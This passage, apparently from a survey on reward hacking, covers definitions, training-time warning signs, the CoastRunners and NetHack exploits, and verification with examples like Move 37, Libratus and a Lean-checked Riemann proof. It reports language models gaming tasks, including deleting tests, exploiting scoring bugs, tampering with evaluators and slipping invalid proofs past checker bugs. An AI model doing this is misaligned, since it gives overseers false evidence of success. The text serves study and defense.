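All the criteria so far judge a finished policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a warning sign that can appear during training. Between one stage t and the next, the proxy return goes up and an independent assessment of the task goes down:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{t+1})>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_t),\qquad J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{t+1})<J_{\text{true}}(\pi_t)$$

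Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true and proxy returns both rose at first, then the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. A judge who watches both curves can stop training at that point and go back to an earlier policy.

Wahi points out that the sign does not appear with every exploit. Some exploits are present from the start, and others raise the proxy without changing the quality of the work. In one production system, a revised prompt used vocabulary that an automated judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The sign would not have appeared in this case because nothing got worse.

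A check for a falling finishing rate could also have missed the boat's exploit. OpenAI's account gives the boat's final behaviour and score, but not how often it finished at each stage of training. If the agent first learned to race and later switched to the lagoon, its finishing rate fell. If it found the lagoon before it had ever finished, the rate was zero throughout, and the check would have had no fall to detect.

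A related measure is the *proxy gap*, the difference between the two returns. Wahi defines it as

$$g(\pi)=J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), subtracts the other way round for each individual output, so readers have to check the sign before comparing figures. The gap is also meaningful only if both returns are on the same scale. If CoastRunners awarded ten times as many points per target, the gap would grow roughly tenfold without any change in the boat's behaviour. A large gap can also be harmless, since a proxy that overstates every policy's return by 50 points still ranks the policies correctly. Wahi recommends reporting both returns separately, and suggests subtracting the starting policy's gap to show how much optimisation has added.

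*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies a similar idea to single actions. It says that reward hacking occurs when some action in some situation has a proxy reward far above its true reward. This criterion helps to locate a fault, such as a target that gives full reward on its hundredth hit. But it is too broad for judging behaviour, because one over-rewarded action would count as reward hacking even if the agent never took it.

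### What the designer would reject

Another criterion does not require a formula for the true return. In *steve2152's Shortform*, a discussion thread he began in 2019, Byrnes defines reward hacking as getting a high reward through strategies that the reward's designer did not want. The designer may never have thought about a strategy beforehand, so the useful test is whether they would reject it once they understood how it works.

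Understanding a behavior matters because an exploit can look like success at first, and a good solution can look like a mistake. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, people watched video clips and judged whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only looked like a grasp, and the judges approved behavior they would have rejected from another angle. Some Go players who saw AlphaGo's Move 37 thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move turned out to be a winning one.

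Even an expert who understands a strategy may reject it for a reason unrelated to exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and war. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built fleets and left its western border open to France. Most French players did not attack, and the strategy was extremely effective. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspects that experienced players could raise their average results by copying it. He still won't play the full opening, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. The program earned its reward by winning games fairly, but Zijlstra wants consistent results as well as a high average. Designers who share that preference need to state it before training.

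This criterion settles the boat case quickly, because nobody who wanted a racing agent would accept the boat's behavior in the lagoon after watching it. The criterion's weakness is that people can change their minds about what they wanted after seeing the score. A judge should therefore ask why a behavior was rejected and check that reason against the outcome the designers stated beforehand.

### Faulty rewards and faulty environments

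Once a judge has identified an exploit, the next step is to find the fault that allowed it. Dharna and colleagues distinguish rewards that reinforce the wrong behavior from environments that fail to enforce the intended task. In StarCraft II, for example, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. One army's shields regenerate. The agents learned to let these shields recover and then damage them again, even though they could have destroyed the units. Regeneration is a normal rule of the game, so the fault was in the reward.

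Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The robot was rewarded for distance, which is reasonable for a walking task. The fault was in the simulated physics. Changing the reward could have stopped the sliding but would not have fixed that fault.

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy, and the boat example shows why. Designers could end the circling by changing the reward so that each target counts only once, or by changing the environment so that targets don't reappear.

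The distinction also affects how a judge applies the formal definitions. Skalse and colleagues, and Laidlaw and colleagues, compare two rewards within one environment. If the true reward also measures only distance, the sliding robot does well on both, and the comparison reveals no problem. The judge has to measure the true return where the agent will work, or specify in the true reward that sliding does not count as walking.

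### The dispute over "reward hacking"

People now use "reward hacking" for any case in which a model cheats on a test, not only during training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term for everything from the circling boat to language models that steal answer keys. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies it to models that exploit bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores.

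Byrnes objects that a model receives no reward when a customer uses it. If OpenAI's o3 deletes a customer's tests instead of fixing their code, that is bad, but in his view it is not reward hacking. The model might have picked up the habit by being rewarded for cheating in training, or training might have made it pursue results ruthlessly even though it never cheated there.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes the two behaviours. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens when training reinforces a strategy that developers wish the reward had not scored highly. *Task gaming* happens when a model cheats on a task described to it, such as by making visible tests pass. Either can occur alone. A reward model that overvalues the word "genuinely" can teach a model to overuse it, which involves no task gaming. Training on documents about reward hacking can induce task gaming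 even if the reward is not faulty. The essay proposes reserving "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation, and counts the boat as an example.

The two are often connected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its specifications more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. In a footnote quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR acknowledges that its evaluations give the model no reward, and treats cheating on them as evidence of what the model learned in training. This inference about the cause needs support from the training records.

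Some cheating violates even the literal specification. Byrnes imagines a customer who asks a model to debug some code and adds "Don't cheat", after which the model deletes the tests. Such instructions can fail in practice. Rogero reproduces METR figures for a task on which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and still 80% after METR added "Please do not cheat."

A judge who finds a doctored test can rule the result invalid whatever term they use for the cheating. They should also record which score the model was optimizing, because training on a better reward may not fix cheating that came from another kind of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly warns against combining different mechanisms into a single reward-hacking rate.

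### Why novelty and motive do not settle it

The outcome definitions compare returns, or compare the result with the stated intention. None depends on how unusual a strategy is, so an ordinary strategy can still be an exploit. In a 2021 competition for agents that play NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. As Dharna and colleagues explain, this earned points without getting the agents any closer to the amulet, which is the goal of the game. Human players kill monsters too, so this strategy would have looked less suspicious than filling Germany with fleets.

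Novelty is still a good reason to look more closely, and Laidlaw and colleagues give a mathematical account of why. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, Δ the improvement in proxy return and D the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the reference policy's. With improvements measured in standard deviations of each reward under the reference policy, they prove that

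$$\text{true improvement}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}\right)$$

provided that the new policy does nothing the reference policy would never do. Take r = 0.8 and Δ = 1.5. With D = 4, the true return must improve by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. With D = 25, the bound is (1.5 − 3)/0.8, or about −1.9, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. The second policy may still be excellent, but the old correlation can't vouch for it, and the judge needs other evidence. (The same result underlies a training method that penalises departures from the reference policy.)

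These definitions also leave out motive. The boat had no concept of a race to win. According to METR, some language models do show awareness that users would disapprove. That awareness bears on what they may do in other tasks, but not on whether the code they submitted works. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in text games to see whether agents use them, and it likewise treats as a separate question whether an agent triggered one deliberately or while exploring.

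### If nobody can write down the true reward

The main objection is that every definition of an exploit relies on a true reward or an intended outcome. If designers could write either down, they would train on it and have no exploits.

However, judging behaviour requires a much less complete definition of success than training does. A training reward has to score every behaviour the agent might try, including ones nobody has imagined, while a judge only has to decide whether one observed behaviour did the job, or which of two policies did it better. Krakovna and colleagues note that people can often recognise success more easily than they can define it in advance. For example, OpenAI could see that the boat was going in circles even though it had no formula for good racing.

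A judge can also work with several rough versions of the goal. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could in principle specify their preferences given enough time, and treat the difficulty as "specification uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about which specification is right. For CoastRunners, the candidates might be finishing time, finishing position or distance covered along the course. The circling boat does badly on all of them, so the judge need not choose one. If a behavior does well on some candidates and badly on others, the designers must resolve the conflict.

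Wahi calls true reward "an idealization" and lists substitutes that researchers use, such as independently written tests or expert review. A study should state what its substitute measures. Laidlaw and colleagues used the larger reward model as the true reward in their language-model task, but did not train on it because they had found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation. An imperfect measure that would fail as a training target can therefore still be used for evaluation, as long as nobody optimises against it.

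The objection still holds where people disagree about the outcome, or where the agent can change what they want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system that could satisfy its users either by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A judge who asked users afterwards would be relying on a measure that the system had already influenced, so at least part of the standard has to be set before the system is switched on.

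### What to write down before training

The designers should first record the purpose and the intended outcome in terms that someone outside the project could check. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* points out that task descriptions cannot list every permitted and forbidden action, so a list of forbidden moves is a poor substitute for this record. The designers should still include the limits they know about.

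Researchers should then name an independent measure, a reference policy and a margin large enough to rule out chance. If two policies each run 200 races, the difference between their finishing rates has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points, so a 10-point shortfall is a reasonable threshold. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends that researchers report how many independent runs they made, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, what rule they used to identify exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after they close the loophole.

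For CoastRunners, the record might have looked like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why train the agent? | To measure how well it races |
| What should it achieve? | Finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats |
| What is the independent measure? | Share of races finished and finishing time, neither used as reward |
| What is the reference? | Experienced human players on the same course |
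| What counts as an exploit? | A score at or above theirs with a finishing rate at least 10 points lower |
| How much evidence is needed? | 200 races from each of five separately trained agents |
| Can the agent reach the scoring code? | No |
| Who decides unclear cases? | A named person outside the training team, after seeing how the strategy works |

The circling boat would have failed on the fifth line, regardless of anyone's opinion of its driving. If it had circled for ten minutes and then finished, the named person would have reviewed the run and could have compared its finishing time with the stated aim of finishing quickly.

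An agent will eventually do something that the record does not cover. The designers can then add a rule, but they should date it, give the reason for it and apply it to every policy they have already accepted. If the new rule would also exclude a strategy they are happy with, they probably wrote it just to exclude the behavior that surprised them.

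## Surprising solutions that can be checked exactly

In a few fields, the record that designers should write before training already exists. The rules of Go define a win, and a conjecture in mathematics defines what a proof of it must establish. A judge can use these definitions to check a strategy exactly, even if nobody understands it yet. Because the check eventually gives a firm answer, these cases also show how far to trust an expert's first reaction.

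### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it down towards the edge. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that Go players learn from a very young age to do this only on the third or fourth line. Players usually think that a shoulder hit on the fifth line leaves the opponent too much territory between the stone and the edge.

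Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo a few months earlier, reports in a text published by Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance of a player selecting the move. This figure predicts what people would play, and a move that people rarely play can still lead to more wins. According to Google DeepMind, the program combined a search algorithm with two neural networks, one that selects the next move and one that predicts the winner. It had learned from thousands of expert games before it began to play against versions of itself, so it could estimate what a human would do.

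The experts watching could judge the move by little except convention. Some suspected an operator's error, and even the people who had built the program could not tell whether the move was good. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo and watched the match from DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the colleague explaining the moves there was taken aback and briefly stopped talking. For the next hour or two, people in the room were unsure how the game would unfold. AlphaGo won the game, in which both players used up their full two hours and went into overtime (Google, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

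DeepMind wanted a program that wins at Go. The rules define winning completely, and the program could only place stones where the rules allow, so a high score and the intended outcome were the same thing. Move 37 was therefore not an exploit, and this would be true even if no one had ever worked out the purpose of the move.

However, the rules can't be used to check whether a single move was good. A player can win despite a poor move, and one game is weak evidence of how good a policy is. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, but a player would win at least four of five games against an equally strong opponent about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). Stronger evidence came the following winter, when an updated version won 60 online games in a row against leading players. But those games only tested it against opponents who play like professionals, and researchers have since beaten superhuman Go programs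 with strategies no professional would use.

### Bets that looked like a beginner's

Poker adds hidden cards and luck. In January 2017, Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played top professionals at two-player, no-limit Texas Hold'em. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown says that people usually size a bet relative to the pot. With $100 in the pot, they might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if they feel adventurous, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000.

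A bet larger than the pot is an overbet. Strong players had long ignored the idea because, as Brown explains, they associated it with bad players who go all in for no reason. Some arithmetic shows why the same bet can be terrible or excellent. Suppose the pot holds P, a player bets B, and no more cards are to come. An opponent who calls risks B to win P + B, so the call makes money only if the chance of holding the better hand is above

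$$\frac{B}{P+2B}$$

The threshold is one third for a $100 bet into a $100 pot and 49.5% for a $10,000 bet into a $200 pot. A player with the second-best possible hand would normally be delighted, but after the larger bet has to decide whether the program is bluffing nearly half the time. Brown describes professionals who sat for five minutes over this decision. The formula also gives the share of bluffs at which calling and folding are equally good, so a player who bets more can bluff more often.

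A careless player gets no such benefit. A $10,000 bluff at a $200 pot loses money if the opponent calls with a better hand more than about 2% of the time (200/10,200). Anyone patient enough to wait for good cards will catch a player who bluffs this way at random more often than that. Someone watching a single hand can see the size of the bet, but not how often the player makes it with strong hands and how often as a bluff.

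The rules of poker determine exactly who wins each hand, but luck affects the cards, so only a long match can show who plays better. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, report that Libratus beat professionals by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). They put the probability of such a margin by chance at about 0.0002. The professionals lost even though the team gave them a log each evening of every hand the program had held. A player normally sees an opponent's cards only in the roughly one-third of hands that reach a showdown.

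This is strong evidence for the whole policy but weaker evidence for the overbets, because the match did not include a version of Libratus limited to normal bet sizes. Brown defends the overbets by pointing out that experts struggled against them and said afterwards that they would overbet more.

Both episodes show why experts' first reaction to an unfamiliar strategy is weak evidence of its quality. Their experience came from human play, where a shoulder hit on the fifth line was usually a mistake and an enormous bet usually came from a weak player. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts call a move a mistake 95% of the time when it is one, and 80% of the time when it is a good move of a kind they have never seen. A judge who starts at even odds should then be only 54% confident that the move is a mistake after hearing experts condemn it, because they would probably have condemned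 a good one too.

### What human players did afterwards

Expert opinion becomes more useful once people have had time to try an idea. Silver says professionals now study the corner openings of AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. During 40 days of training, it found the openings that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

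Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for this effect in more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after the move played with the chance after the program's choice. This required 58 billion simulated game patterns, or about 10,000 per move. They found that human decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and novelty became associated with better decisions.

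A Go program graded the play, so part of the improvement may come from players memorising moves that such programs prefer. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the influence of AlphaGo's games from that of the Go programs professionals soon began to train with. The study is therefore better evidence that people learned from superhuman play in general than that Move 37 was good.

When other players adopt a program's strategy, their results show how well it works apart from the program that found it, which the program's own games cannot show. If their results improve, the strategy's original success was probably not an accident of one match. But this evidence takes years to arrive, and experts may also adopt a strategy because it is fashionable. A judge who can check a solution exactly does not need to wait for this evidence.

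### A record set of points, and the code that built it

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, applied the same kind of trial and error to mathematics. A language model writes short programs, an evaluator runs each one and scores its output, and the best programs go back to the model as examples to improve on. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A cap set is a collection of points whose n coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n.

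In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and the largest cap set that mathematicians had found contained 496. A program written by FunSearch produced one with 512. Checking it takes a computer a moment. Any two points a and b lie on exactly one line, and the third point on that line is

$$c=-(a+b)\bmod 3$$

A set of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs. If the third point on the line through each pair is missing from the set, the set is a cap set, however strange the method that found it. This check proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that 512 is the maximum.

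FunSearch produced a program rather than a list of points, so the researchers could read how it had built the set. In code for a related construction, they noticed a symmetry. The coordinates fell into four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made the search space much smaller. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and the researchers used the new results to raise the best proven lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

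This kind of search can also raise its score by interfering with the evaluator. The evaluator runs code that a language model wrote, and if that code can reach the scoring routine, it can change the score without finding a larger set. The remedy is to run each candidate in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, then extract only the list of points and count them where the candidate's code has no access. A genuine list of 512 points still passes this test, and changing the score inside the sandbox has no effect on the count.

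### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians used to rely on expert readers to check proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step, and finished in 2014.

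The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written from the start in a form that a computer could check. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from a known series of exceptions. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics.

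Alpöge did not claim to understand all of the proof. He writes in his note that he is presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics," as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

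The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in one day. They state full confidence that it is correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The twelve referees of the Kepler proof were less certain of their result, although they had more time and a far shorter argument to check.

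### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program translates what the author wrote, including shortcuts and automated steps, into a minimal logical language. A much smaller program called the kernel then accepts the translated proof only if each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel can do this without any information about where the proof came from or why it works. A mistake in the large program is usually harmless, because the kernel will reject any faulty step that results.

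The amount of checking that a proof needs depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it puts AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed in the malicious group. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a fault in the checker, just as the boat in CoastRunners found the lagoon. The guide describes four levels of checking:

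| Check | What it catches | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Gaps in this theorem's own proof, honest bugs in proof-writing tools | The imported files and their axioms |
| List of axioms used | Gaps and invented assumptions anywhere the proof relies on them | The honesty of the imported files |
| Replay of the stored proof through the kernel | Theorems that someone inserted without a check | That no code has changed the statement's meaning or tampered with the computer |
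| Comparator | Code that does either of these | The sandbox, the kernel and Lean's logic |

Comparator, a tool for checking proofs, follows the same principle as a safe evaluator for FunSearch. Someone other than the proof's author writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the statement in the separate file. People still have to trust that this statement means what they think it means.

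The Riemann proof went through all of these checks, which Sutherland (2026) logged at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. This matters because someone who altered the library's definition of the zeta function could prove an easier theorem under the same name. One independently written kernel accepted the full proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes.

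Two older checkers stopped without a verdict because they did not support a construction that the proof uses. Sutherland recorded these runs as declined rather than failed, and a newer version of one of them accepted the proof. He ran the checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that found the proof. The verdict does not rest on the model's opinion, so this overlap is not a serious weakness. Sutherland published the files and the commands, and according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.

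### False proofs that pass

Four months earlier, in July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel had accepted it even though it was invalid. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the disproof hid an invalid expression there. Three days later another user, Kiran Gopinathan, had reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

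The disproof was an exploit, but AI helped write both it and the Riemann proof, and Lean's kernel accepted both. A reader could not have distinguished them by the kernel's verdict alone.

The usual defence is to run several kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This is a good argument for accidental errors. If each of two unrelated checkers would miss one mistaken proof in a million, both would miss only about one in a trillion. However, the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, because of a second, unrelated bug. The official kernel never inspected the invalid expression, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted it. A search for proofs that pass does not sample errors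 at random, so multiplying the two probabilities understates the risk.

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug, and nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent kernels still help, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must run current versions. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as most of mathematics does.

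The simpler checks are sometimes enough to catch a bogus proof. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents one that got Lean's check marks by exploiting a mismatch between two ways of running the same code, but the list of axioms exposed it.

*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* announces a wager that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result that passes Comparator, and that experienced Lean programmers will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong formal statement, and better kernels make only the bug less likely.

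### A correct proof of something else

A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they care about. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write and prove a complicated statement that is named "TheRiemannHypothesis" but is not the Riemann hypothesis.

In Mathlib, the hypothesis takes up one line. In ordinary notation, it is

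$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

for every complex number s. A reader has to check each condition. The negative even numbers are the known exceptions. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library has to supply one. A small change could ruin the statement. If it also required the real part of s to be greater than 1, it would be true for a trivial reason, since the zeta function has no zeros there, and a proof of a few lines would pass every kernel.

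The proof's author had no chance to adjust this formal statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. It served the same purpose as the record that designers should write before training. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with it, and the comparison required no judgement.

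Other results have lacked such a fixed reference. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes the tests that the Riemann proof later passed and notes that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's results. According to a passage from the post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, while the main theorem in its code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem, but a reader could wrongly assume this from the phrase "checked in Lean".

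The remaining disputes over OpenAI's largest results are also of this kind. Its Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, passed checkers that members of the community had built themselves. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, mathematicians accept the logic but disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question. In physics, OpenAI proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and presented this as part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak form of existence OpenAI proved, unless further properties of the theory come with it.

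A kernel cannot settle that objection, because it concerns the wording of a prize, not a step in the proof. Experts are in a much better position to answer it than they were to judge Move 37 on sight, because they can compare the formal statement with the official description, take as long as they need, and show each other exactly where the two differ.

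## Scoring the behaviour on measures it was not trained on

Most tasks have no equivalent of the rules of Go or a proof checker. No program can fully settle whether a robot is gripping an object securely or whether an agent's research result is sound, so a judge has to choose an independent measure.

### A grasp and an oracle

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train agents on human opinion. A person watches two short video clips and picks the one closer to the goal, a model learns a reward function that explains these choices, and the agent trains on that function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. The person spent less than an hour on them, while the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

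The gripper that only appeared to hold an object came from the same project. Extra evaluators would have made the same mistake because they would have watched the same camera view. A second camera would have exposed the trick, as would a physical test such as raising the hand to see whether the object came up with it. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This solved the problem by repairing the reward but did not add an independent measure, since the agent still trained on the evaluators' choices.

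In a more elaborate case, *Motif* (Klissarov and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to compare pairs of text messages from the game NetHack and pick the one that looked more like progress, then turned these choices into an extra reward. In one task, the agent also earned 50 points for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues' summary of it.

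When the researchers looked at how the agent played, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed the mold and ate it. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures. The agent approached another monster and waited, without attacking even if the monster attacked first, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The environment checked only what the nearby character looked like, so it recorded a success.

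Recording the dungeon level at the moment of success would have exposed this exploit. Hallucination changes what the character sees but not which level it is on, and the Oracle is never on the first level. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task that counts a success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Their method still solved it, though less often. In the original task, rewording the language model's prompt without changing its meaning produced an agent that went down and found the real Oracle. The success rate alone does not distinguish that agent from the hallucinating one. This still matters when comparing methods, because later work such as *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) kept the original task while noting that agents can hack it.

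### New cases or a new way of judging

Wahi points out that new inputs and new evaluators provide different kinds of independence. New inputs expose an agent that has memorised particular cases, but they don't reveal a flaw in the scoring itself. If OpenAI had filmed the gripper with a hundred new objects from the same angle, it would have appeared to hold them all. Similarly, the NetHack agent would have had roughly the same success rate in new dungeons. A new evaluator catches such flaws, but it can miss memorisation if it scores only the old cases.

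The judge should therefore guess how the score could be high without success, then look for a measure that would stay low in that case. A panel of language models is often a poor choice. As Wahi notes, its members can share a bias toward long answers or familiar phrasing, so their agreement may only reflect that bias.

The measure also has to reflect what the designers care about. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to give insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. They rewarded the agents for keeping medical risk low. The independent measure was the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, which the study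 counts as misalignment. The proxy in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose task had the opposite fault of putting price above health. A doctor and a patient who pays for insulin could reasonably disagree about which policy is the exploit, and more data would not settle the disagreement.

### Comparing the two scores during training

Wahi gives an example that is small enough to calculate exactly. A model can produce five different answers. The automatic scorer is roughly right about the three common ones, but it gives its highest marks to two rare answers that are poor. Someone draws several answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Wahi's numbers give these averages:

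| Answers drawn | Automatic score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

At 10 draws, the scorer would appear to work well. At 100, the score is higher still, but the chosen answers are slightly worse than a single unselected one. The answer the scorer rates highest makes up only 0.5% of the model's output, so 10 draws include it about 5% of the time and 1,000 draws almost always do. The judge therefore needs both scores at several stages, including the latest. Quality can also fall from the start, as it does when Wahi moves the scorer's largest error to the most common answer.

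Greater capability can have a similar effect to more draws. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulators and varied the size of the neural network. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In the traffic simulator, smaller networks let the automated car merge, while larger ones blocked the ramp, the same exploit as in Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic test. This was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results. In an Atari game, longer training eventually lowered the true reward too.

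Most of these proxies correlated positively with the true reward, even in agents that were exploiting them. This is possible because the correlation is measured across runs of one policy. Runs with more proxy reward may also have more true reward, even if the policy's average true reward is far below that of the previous policy. The judge should therefore compare the averages of successive policies instead of relying on a correlation.

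Pan and colleagues also tested whether a judge could spot bad policies without the true reward. They flagged policies whose actions differed from a trusted policy's, so their detectors measured only how unusual a policy was. A perfect detector would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 100% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. On the pandemic task, one way of measuring the difference scored 45% and another 88%, but the better one scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks.

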